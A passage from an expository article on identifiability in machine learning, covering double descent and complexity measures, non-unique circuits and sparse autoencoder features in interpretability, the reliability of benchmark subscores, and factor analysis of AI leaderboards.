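where the eⱼ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix for noise of variance 1. In this example they are 9, 1 and 0, which gives 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4. The zero belongs to the combination of coefficients that the data can't determine. A penalty of λ = 9 reduces the trace to 0.6. As λ approaches zero the trace approaches 2, but it never reaches 3, because two observations can't support more than two effective parameters.

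### Does the second descent survive a different count?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that some double descent curves come from adding two kinds of parameter one after the other. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. They first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, neither produced a second descent. The second descent appeared only where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it.

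The random-feature regression also switches between two ways of adding parameters, though less obviously. Until there are as many features as observations, each new feature adds a dimension that the regression fits to the outcomes. After that, the smallest-norm solution still fits only as many dimensions as there are observations, and more features only improve the choice of those dimensions. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks in test error by changing the order in which they added the two kinds of parameter.

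They then looked for one measure of complexity that would cover all these cases. The trace doesn't work, because once a regression fits its training data exactly, every training prediction equals its own outcome and the trace stays at n, the number of observations. Their measure uses the weights in predictions for new inputs instead:

p = (n/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)²

where m is the number of new inputs and sᵢ(xⱼ) is the weight of training outcome i in the prediction for new input xⱼ.

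Suppose the regression above has no penalty and a new input has features (2, −1, 0). If the analyst uses only the first two features, the only exact fit predicts −y₁ + 2y₂, and the measure is 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. With all three features, the smallest-norm exact fit predicts −0.11y₁ + 0.89y₂, and the measure drops to 1.6. A one-unit error in y₂ now shifts the prediction by 0.89 instead of 2. The extra coefficient makes the prediction less sensitive to noise, although the trace is 2 in both cases.

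When Curth and colleagues plotted error against this measure, the second descent disappeared and the curve became U-shaped for trees, boosting (which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors) and random-feature regression. They did not test deep networks.

In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) object that this measure is implicitly defined by the error on new data. If so, the measure should be expected to peak where the error does. They make the same objection to *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024), which measures a model's complexity as the number of features with which ordinary regression would have an equally large gap between training and test error.

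Allerbo and Schön measure complexity by how much the feature vectors of different inputs differ. They average the squared cosine of the angle over all pairs of feature vectors and subtract the result from 1. For the two training observations above, this gives 0.20 with two features and 0.36 with three, so complexity rises where the measure of Curth and colleagues falls from 10 to 1.6. On this scale, the second descent remains for random features and forests but disappears for neural networks. The disagreement is about what should count as complexity, not about the measured errors, and so far no measure is generally accepted.

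The question may matter little in practice for large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest that the reason may be regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a fit from becoming extreme, such as stopping training early.

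None of these results makes the weights identifiable. In the three-feature regression, the smallest-norm rule acts like a prior because it picks one of many exact fits without evidence that its coefficients are the true ones.

### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want a simple explanation of the steps by which a network produces its output, which is more useful than the true value of a particular weight. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs and reproduces the behaviour of interest on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify only one such explanation.

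They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons that feed into it. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 explanations in total across the 85 circuits.

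The 85 circuits must overlap heavily because the network has only six hidden neurons, but some of the explanations describe different algorithms. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and report whether either is true. Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs.

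An interchange intervention tests what happens inside the network. Suppose a researcher believes certain neurons record whether at least one input is 1. The researcher runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0 and saves the activity of those neurons, then runs it on 1 and 0 and replaces their activity with the saved activity. If the belief is right, the output should change from 1 to 0. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

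Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so this test did not distinguish between them either.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures exclude the networks' larger circuits, which were too numerous to check.

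Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so it only weakly constrains what happens inside the network, and each further task adds another constraint. In these networks, however, adding tasks did not narrow the explanations to one.

Larger networks can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

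Separately trained networks can also differ in how they do the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that tracked with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of hidden units on which swaps succeeded more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so a perfect test score didn't determine even the size of the circuit.

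### Aligning a network with an algorithm it does not run

The swaps described so far replace the activity of whole neurons. Many researchers think networks spread a piece of information over many neurons, so they use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then use the inverse map to convert the result back. They train the map to make the swaps succeed as often as possible, so it has parameters of its own and can overfit.

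*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables can take any form, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that performs the task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that every layer retains all the information about the input and can produce every output when given suitable activity. A sufficiently complicated map can then read the whole input from a layer and write in whatever activity leads to the required output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

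The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested whether a simple algorithm that tracks the order of the names could be aligned with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm could be aligned with all of the models, and the alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

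For the largest of these models, a flexible non-linear map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, followed the model's progress much more closely. In a smaller network trained on a different task, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small.

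One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests these maps too had learned part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) adds that some linear maps can find spurious pathways, in which unrelated features combine to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The network might still have a genuine variable for grammatical number, stored in a non-linear form. Restricting the map leaves fewer possible explanations, but it can exclude the right one.

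Testing the map on new cases is a more direct check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule for finding the recipient. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend a similar standard on philosophical grounds. They respond to an old worry that almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation, given enough freedom to relabel its states. In their view, which computation a system performs is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

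Testing on new names revealed the problem with this particular map, but such a test can rule out one explanation in favor of another only if the two make different predictions for the new cases. They may make the same predictions for ordinary new examples from the same source. In the experiments where training and test sentences shared the same names, the maps passed the test on sentences they had never seen.

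### Sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points

Some researchers begin with a list of the concepts a network represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program trained to produce such a list. Its encoder turns a layer's activity into a long row of numbers called latents, most of which are zero for any one piece of text. Its decoder assigns each latent a direction and adds the directions to reconstruct the original activity. Researchers hope each latent will stand for a recognisable concept, such as a percent sign or an adverb of frequency.

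In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the list depends on chance. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

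The order of the latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, where 1 means an identical direction. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a larger autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, an average of about 35% of each one's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

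Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description correctly predicted most of the passages where it was active. An autoencoder trained from a different start can therefore miss concepts that researchers would recognise. Some safety researchers hope to list every feature in a network and check that none leads to behaviour such as lying, but a list from a single autoencoder isn't complete enough to support that conclusion.

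The overlap depends on the method, so 30% is not a general property of sparse autoencoders. The overlap was smaller for autoencoders with more latents and grew with longer training. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. An older design, which penalises the total activity of the latents, gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of that kind had found more than 90% of latents shared. Still, the 30% result shows that good reconstruction is not enough to determine the list of latents.

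More data of the same kind doesn't always help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is the same problem as in the two-skill test, and it has the same solution, which is to find or write texts in which only one of the features occurs.

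*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for conditions that would make the results repeatable. It calls an autoencoder near-identifiable if repeated training on the same kind of data gives nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values for each input. Similar directions alone aren't sufficient, because if two directions almost coincide, a small change in either can move activity from one latent to the other without changing the reconstruction. The researchers prove near-identifiability under a measurable condition that limits this kind of redundancy among small groups of directions, and they propose training autoencoders to satisfy it. Even fully repeatable results could be wrong if the network doesn't store its concepts in the form the autoencoder assumes.

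### When several explanations are good enough

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or change what a network does may need only an explanation that works. Choosing the simplest explanation would not have produced a unique answer in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a quite different explanation because it includes one more neuron. They also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria at once. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe a sparse autoencoder's latents as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but do not claim that they are the features the network uses.

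How acceptable this is depends on the decision being made. Suppose two circuits both reproduce a network's answers, and an engineer wants to remove a harmful behaviour by disabling one of them. If the other can produce the same behaviour alone, the behaviour may remain, even though the first circuit passed every test as an explanation. The engineer needs to know what happens when each circuit is disabled, and comparing their outputs doesn't show that.

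Brown and colleagues relied only on the predictions shared by all 704 of their sets of reaction rates, and researchers could do the same with circuits. If the circuits predict different results for a planned intervention, the intervention is worth carrying out because its result will rule some of them out. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large network, so a prediction shared by the few that researchers have found is weaker evidence than one shared by all of them.

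## Scores for the categories of a single benchmark

Most people who evaluate AI systems see only the systems' answers, usually to a benchmark, which is a standard set of items for comparing systems. Publishers of benchmarks often add subscores for categories of items, such as chemistry or law. Each subscore is another quantity to estimate from the same answers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert review of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The experts recorded 363 cases with scores for some subset of the items (subscores) and 91 without. Bean and colleagues don't explain why these add up to 454 rather than 445, so the 80% share with subscores is approximate. When two experts coded the same article, they agreed 71% of the time on whether it had subscores. Subscores are still clearly common, but only 16% of the benchmarks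 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The error in a category score

If an AI system passes 70% of 1,000 items, the standard error of its pass rate is 1.4 percentage points. Dividing the items into equal categories has this effect, if the pass rate stays near 70%:

| Categories | Items in each | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference between two | Gap that exceeds the usual 95% range |
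|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | – | – |
| 20 | 50 | 6.5 points | 9.2 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 | 14.5 points | 20.5 points | 40 points |

The difference between two category scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is about √2 times that of either score. With 50 items in each category, scores of 75% on chemistry and 60% on law are weak evidence that the system is better at chemistry.

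Comparing more categories produces more false alarms, where an analyst sees a difference that doesn't exist. If the system's true pass rate is 70% in all 20 categories, the best and worst observed scores will typically be about 24 points apart. An analyst who compares all 190 pairs of categories and calls two different whenever the gap exceeds 18 points will get, on average, nine or ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing the accepted 5% risk by the number of comparisons, but two categories must then be about 33 points apart to count as different.

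With 100 categories of ten items, chance alone would give about five categories a score of 40% or less and about three a perfect score. Someone who looked only at these extremes could write a convincing profile of strengths and weaknesses for a system that has neither. (The standard error formula also gives a perfect score an error of zero, so categories with no observed failures need a different calculation.)

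### Reliability and shrinkage

The standard error describes one AI system's score. Whether a subscore can tell several systems apart also depends on how much they differ. Reliability combines the two:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A system's true score is the pass rate it would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. Reliability also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests.

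If the true pass rates of a group of AI systems average about 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 50-item category has an error variance of 42, so its reliability is 100/(100 + 42), or 0.70. A ten-item category has a reliability of only 0.32. If the group includes only the leading systems, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability of the 50-item category drops to 9/(9 + 42), or 0.18, although the items and the standard error are the same. A benchmark can therefore have high reliability across a mixture of old and new systems and be of little use for choosing between the two best.

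Studies of language models sometimes use the word in another sense. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes work in which researchers treat an AI system as a single entity and check whether its answers stay stable when they vary the items slightly or reorder the options. A system can be perfectly stable in this sense even if the benchmark can't rank it against other systems.

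Reliability also determines how much of an unusual score to believe. The best straight-line estimate of a true score is

estimate = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

Suppose the group average is 70% and one AI system scores 50%. With a reliability of 0.70, the estimate for that system is 56%, and with a reliability of 0.32 it is 64%. This adjustment is called shrinkage. It moves a noisy estimate towards an average, and moves it further when there is less data. Statisticians also call it partial pooling, because it is a compromise between estimating each group separately and making one estimate for all of them.

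An analyst can adjust one AI system's category scores in the same way. The overall pass rate replaces the group average, and the weight is the share of the variance between category scores that reflects real differences. Suppose the 20 category scores have a variance of 67. Chance accounts for 42 of this, and the remaining 25 means the true rates have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The weight is 25/67, or 0.37, so a category that scored 55% gets an estimate of 64%. The typical error falls from 6.5 points to about 4.

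These gains assume that the categories resemble one another, with no extreme exceptions. If the system's true rate in one category is 50%, the shrunken estimate for that category will average 62% or 63%, which hides most of the weakness. The weight is also uncertain, because it depends on a variance estimated from only 20 scores. The estimate of 25 in this example has a standard error of about 22, so the data are weak evidence that the categories differ at all.

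Psychologists have worked with reliability for over a century, and many of their tests still fall short of their own standards. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) applied the same calculations to 889 data sets of people's answers to cognitive tests, clinical questionnaires, personality inventories and attitude scales. Under a lenient definition of reliability, which counts the error left after shrinkage, 30% of the data sets fell below the conventional minimum of 0.80. Under a strict definition, which counts the error of scores without shrinkage, 52% did. Random error in the reliability estimates accounted for only about 1% of their variation among data sets.

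Published reliabilities look better than this. Lee cites earlier research which found that they almost always exceed 0.70, with a suspicious number exactly at the conventional thresholds. Lee also cites a study of one self-esteem questionnaire whose reliability ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 across 34 samples. These figures for human respondents don't carry over to AI systems, but a benchmark's reliability also depends on which systems are tested, so it should be reported with a list of them.

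### Haberman's test

A reliable subscore can still be redundant, because the total score may already contain the same information. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting a subscore only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. This rule accounts for both unreliability and redundancy.

The measure of prediction is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. An analyst who knows nothing about a particular test-taker would predict the average subscore, and the PRMSE is the share of the resulting squared error that a better predictor removes. For the observed subscore, it equals the subscore's reliability. For the total score, it is

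(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

The total score has less random error than a subscore because it rests on more items, but it measures something broader than the category. A subscore is worth reporting when the total score's extra breadth matters more than its smaller random error.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the rule to a test for future primary-school teachers. It has four categories of 30 items each:

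| Category | PRMSE of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | PRMSE of a weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Mathematics passes, because 0.85 is more than 0.76. Social studies fails, because the total score predicts a candidate's true social studies score better than the candidate's social studies answers do. The other two categories also fail.

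The last column uses a weighted average of the subscore and the total, which is a form of shrinkage. A fictional candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. The subscore alone gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score, the total alone gives 18.3, and the weighted average gives 14.4. The weighted average was more accurate than either single predictor in all four categories, including the three that failed. However, it makes her mathematics result depend partly on her reading answers.

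High reliability doesn't guarantee a pass. Sinharay and colleagues work through a school reading test with 55 items on the meaning of words and 18 on comprehension. The word-meaning subscore has a reliability of 0.85, the same as the mathematics subscore. The variance of the total score is 66.15 and its reliability is 0.87, so its true variance is 57.55. The true variance of the word-meaning subscore is 37.59, and its covariance with the true total is 46.45. The squared correlation is

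46.45² / (37.59 × 57.55) = 0.997

and multiplying by 0.87 gives a PRMSE of 0.87 for the total. The subscore's 0.85 falls just short. Since 55 of the 73 items are about word meaning, the total measures almost the same thing with more items. The comprehension subscore fails by more, with 0.59 against 0.78.

To show that scores for short categories are unreliable, Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science items of the teachers' test into three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten items per subject. On the first form, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, so they seemed much stronger in mathematics. Only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second form. Another 373 candidates scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, and 49% of them scored higher in science on the second. A teacher who assigned extra lessons based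 on the first form would often have chosen the wrong subject.

Few subscores in real use pass the test. *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) surveyed 25 operational tests, and 16 had no subscore that added anything to the total. In the other nine, only some subscores did. In simulations, a subscore generally needed about 20 items to pass, and the correlation between true subscores had to be below about 0.85. The teachers' test shows that even 30 items can be too few.

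Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, condensed a large simulation into a formula that test developers can use in advance:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation

The correlation here is between the subscore and the score on the rest of the test, after correcting for random error in both. A subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1. For a subscore with a reliability of 0.70, this requires a correlation below about 0.76, and for one with a reliability of 0.85, it requires a correlation below about 0.87. If the correlation is 0.95, the reliability must also exceed 0.95. The equation comes from simulations of licensing exams, so it is only a rough guide for other tests.

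Haberman's rule also treats the reliabilities and correlations as known, but the analyst has to estimate them from a sample. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) therefore shows how to add significance tests, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) addresses the same problem. Sampling error in these estimates matters little with several thousand candidates but could matter a great deal on a benchmark with results from only 30 AI systems.

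### Do the categories of AI benchmarks measure different things?

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies Haberman's test to an AI benchmark, but the formula shows what a benchmark would need to pass. Suppose the earlier benchmark, with 20 categories of 50 items, is given to AI systems whose true rates in each category have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true rates in any two categories have a correlation of 0.9, the total predicts a true subscore with a PRMSE of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the subscore itself. So every category fails, and each would need about 190 items to pass, or 3,800 in all. If the correlation is 0.6, the total's PRMSE is 0.60, and every category passes with 50 items.

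The closest thing to such a test is a study of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject domains. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines whether the domains correspond to separate abilities. It analyzes how 29 AI systems, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7, answered 428 multiple-choice questions without images. Only four domains had at least 50 of these questions.

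One check describes each question by its 29 passes and fails. If chemistry is a separate ability, the chemistry questions should have similar results, because the same AI systems should tend to pass them. The domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the three main patterns in these results, which could be chance. In simulated data where each AI system had a single ability for all domains, the labels explained 3.1% on average, and only a value above 4.2% would have counted as evidence of separate abilities.

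A negative result from 29 AI systems would mean little if the method couldn't detect separate abilities, so Sharma and colleagues also simulated systems with two or three. Their analyses would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small differences. The ranking of the real systems also varied between domains somewhat more than we would expect from a single ability. The evidence therefore suggests that these subscores don't measure eight distinct skills, but it doesn't show that the systems are equally good at everything. It also doesn't cover the short-answer questions, which make up about three quarters of the full benchmark.

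In the study, two halves of the question set ranked the 29 systems very consistently, and the whole set had a reliability of 0.96. That figure is high partly because the systems differed widely in ability, from a small open model to the leaders. The questions gave the most information about systems of moderate ability and much less about the strongest ones, so the high reliability doesn't mean that the set can order the leaders.

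Breaking scores down can still be useful, because an overall score depends on how many items the benchmark happens to include on each topic. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly AI systems perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks and found that evenness differed greatly between benchmarks. On the uneven ones, the overall score tends to exaggerate how broadly competent a system is, and removing items from overrepresented subdomains changes the score substantially. A measure of unevenness has to allow for chance, though, because small subdomains will have uneven scores even when the underlying ability is the same.

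Someone who shortens a benchmark to save money can also make its subscores less accurate without noticing. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a paper on selecting smaller sets of items, points out that errors in the scores for different capabilities can cancel out. If the shortened version overstates a system's coding score by 10 points and understates its mathematics score by 10, the average of the two is still correct. A developer who checks only the overall score would conclude that the shortened version works.

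Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors identify the components of what they want to measure and measure each one separately. Given these results, that advice is sound for a new benchmark, whose designer can still write enough items for each component, but harder to follow for an existing one. Sinharay and colleagues describe a test of computer and information skills for which an expert committee had named seven areas of performance. The data showed only one underlying factor, and the publishers report only an overall score.

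Automatic labelling makes it easy to name more categories than the items can support. In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) proposes that AI systems write test items from a machine-readable map of skills, but warns that listing skills doesn't guarantee that a pool of items can tell them apart. Sinharay and colleagues' simplest remedy is to merge categories, for example by combining theoretical and applied physics into one physics score, which is broader but more reliable.

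### Finding weaknesses in small categories

Merging all the categories into one score would hide failures limited to particular categories, which developers often want to find. EvalTree, a method from 2025, searches a tree of capabilities for significant weaknesses. Broad capabilities in the tree branch into narrower ones, and items that test a narrow capability also count towards the broader one above it.

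Pooling related categories makes a weakness they share easier to detect. Suppose an AI system passes 70% of a benchmark's items overall, but its true rate is only 50% in five related categories of ten items each. With a test that gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, the analyst has a 38% chance of detecting the weakness in a given one of these categories. If the analyst tests all five together as one category of 50 items, the chance rises to about 90%. But if the system is weak in only one of the five and passes 70% in the other four, the pooled test has only about a 14% chance of detecting the weakness, and it is better to test the narrow category directly.

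Searching at both levels catches more of these cases but requires more tests. A tree with 100 narrow categories and 20 broad ones would produce about six false alarms on an AI system that is equally good at everything. The categories a search picks out will also tend to look worse than they are, because the search selects partly for bad luck. Running the system on fresh items from those categories corrects both problems and requires far fewer new items than enlarging all 120 categories.

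Categories can also overlap instead of forming a tree. Suppose a hospital group tests an AI system on 1,000 scans from patients in five age groups, of two sexes and at ten hospitals. Each of the 100 combinations has ten scans, so an accuracy of 70% in one combination has a standard error of 14.5 points. In 2024, Herlihy and colleagues proposed structured regression for overlapping population subgroups like these. The simplest version estimates each combination's accuracy as an overall accuracy plus adjustments for age group, sex and hospital. This takes 15 parameters instead of 100 and reduces the standard error for each combination to 5.6 points.

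The smaller error depends on assuming that the adjustments add up, so that age makes the same difference at every hospital. If the system fails on older women at one hospital because of the scanner there, the additive model will spread that failure over all older patients, all women and all patients at the hospital. The analyst can allow each pair of characteristics to interact, but this raises the number of parameters to 64 and the standard error to 11.6 points, which removes most of the improvement over separate estimates. If the hospital group has reason to suspect the scanner, it will learn more from another hundred scans of older women taken on that machine.

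## Capability factors drawn from leaderboards

A benchmark that reports subscores uses its items to estimate more quantities than one overall score. Leaderboards are public tables of many AI systems' scores on many benchmarks. Researchers who study them instead try to summarize many scores with a few latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that each affect scores on several benchmarks. A factor might be general reasoning ability or knowledge of facts. The researchers have to estimate the factors, their effect on each benchmark and their number from the same table of scores.

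### The factor model

Factor analysis writes each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one AI system's scores on p benchmarks, f lists its values on k factors, and e lists the errors. The weights in the table L are called loadings. Analysts usually rescale each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors are independent of one another and include both chance and anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as an odd answer format.

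With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose three benchmarks have correlations of 0.72 (first and second), 0.63 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third). The square of the first loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so that loading is 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. The factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance of the three benchmarks, or 65% on average.

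Many leaderboard studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. It finds the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance, then the one with the next largest variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. In the example, the first eigenvalue is 2.28 out of a total of 3, or 76%. This is more than the factor's 65% because the component includes part of each benchmark's error. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that PCA amounts to a factor model in which benchmarks have no errors of their own. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

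With two or more factors, the data don't uniquely identify the loadings. Suppose the factors are mathematics and reading, and are uncorrelated. A mathematics benchmark loads 0.8 on the first only, a reading benchmark loads 0.8 on the second only, and a benchmark of word problems loads 0.6 on each. The analyst could instead use a factor for overall ability, with loadings of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.85, and another for the difference between mathematics and reading, with loadings of 0.57, −0.57 and 0. Both versions imply the same correlations, so testing more AI systems would not show which is right. Switching between such versions is called rotation.

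Most analysts choose a rotation by convention. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) mentions rotations that make the loadings as sparse as possible, which makes the factors easier to name. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui et al., 2025) gives each family of AI systems, such as Llama 3, its own starting level on each ability, then adds the effect of a system's size and training data. To choose the rotation, it uses anchor benchmarks, each assumed to measure only one ability. These serve the same purpose as the one-skill items in the two-skill test. An anchor works only if the benchmark requires a single ability, and the analyst needs evidence other than the scores to know that it does.

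### How many factors the scores can support

Scores on p benchmarks provide p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances. A model with k factors has pk loadings and p error variances, but rotation leaves k(k − 1)/2 of the loadings free to be set by convention. The number of observed quantities left over is

p(p + 1)/2 − pk − p + k(k − 1)/2 = ((p − k)² − (p + k))/2

When this is negative, the model has more unknowns than equations. The maximum is one factor for four benchmarks, three for six, seven for twelve and thirteen for nineteen. With six benchmarks and three factors, there are as many unknowns as equations, so the data can't test the model. Like the earlier counting rules, this one ignores sampling error, and satisfying it doesn't guarantee that the parameters are identifiable. PCA has no such limit, since it always returns as many components as there are benchmarks.

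The number of AI systems sets a second limit on how many dimensions an analysis can find. Analysts subtract the average from each benchmark's scores, so the last system's deviations follow from those of the others, and n systems can show at most n − 1 dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) comes close to this limit. It divides AI systems into periods by release date and applies PCA to four benchmarks within each. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight systems from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four systems from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that systems trained to reason at length had begun to specialise. However, random scores for four systems on four benchmarks would give the first component about 60% on average, and Krakauer says that four systems are too few to confirm a second factor.

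A long list of AI systems can also contain few independent ones, because many belong to the same family, meaning they are slightly retrained copies of one original. Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true values as the number of families grows and the number of systems in each family stays fixed. Adding another hundred variants of Llama 3 would not have the same effect, because it would only enlarge one family.

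### Ten studies and their answers

Kearns reviews three early studies that reached different results. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 AI systems and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to the small sample. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 systems, leaving 591. They tried to sort the benchmarks by a theory of human abilities, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. In the same year, Ruan and colleagues used the first three principal components of scores on seven benchmarks to predict how 77 systems would do on other tasks. They chose three components because that number worked best.

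Several later studies use Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Maimon and colleagues also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance, and found eight skills in the scores of 60 AI systems on 44 tasks. In a table of this shape, Kaiser's rule gives little protection against mistaking noise for skills, because even with purely random scores, chance correlations would push more than 15 of the 44 eigenvalues above 1. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

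Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same size as the score table and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of the random ones. Three papers applied it to benchmark scores, and each kept a single component. The component explained 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), 75% across ten in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), and 95% across 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026).

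Others choose the number of factors that works best on held-out data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some of the known scores in an incomplete table of 84 AI systems and 133 benchmarks, predicted them from the rest, and found that the errors were smallest with two dimensions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses answers to individual questions and keeps three factors because three remained stable when the data were split at random. It labels them quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions.

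| Study | AI systems | Benchmarks or tasks | Dimensions | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
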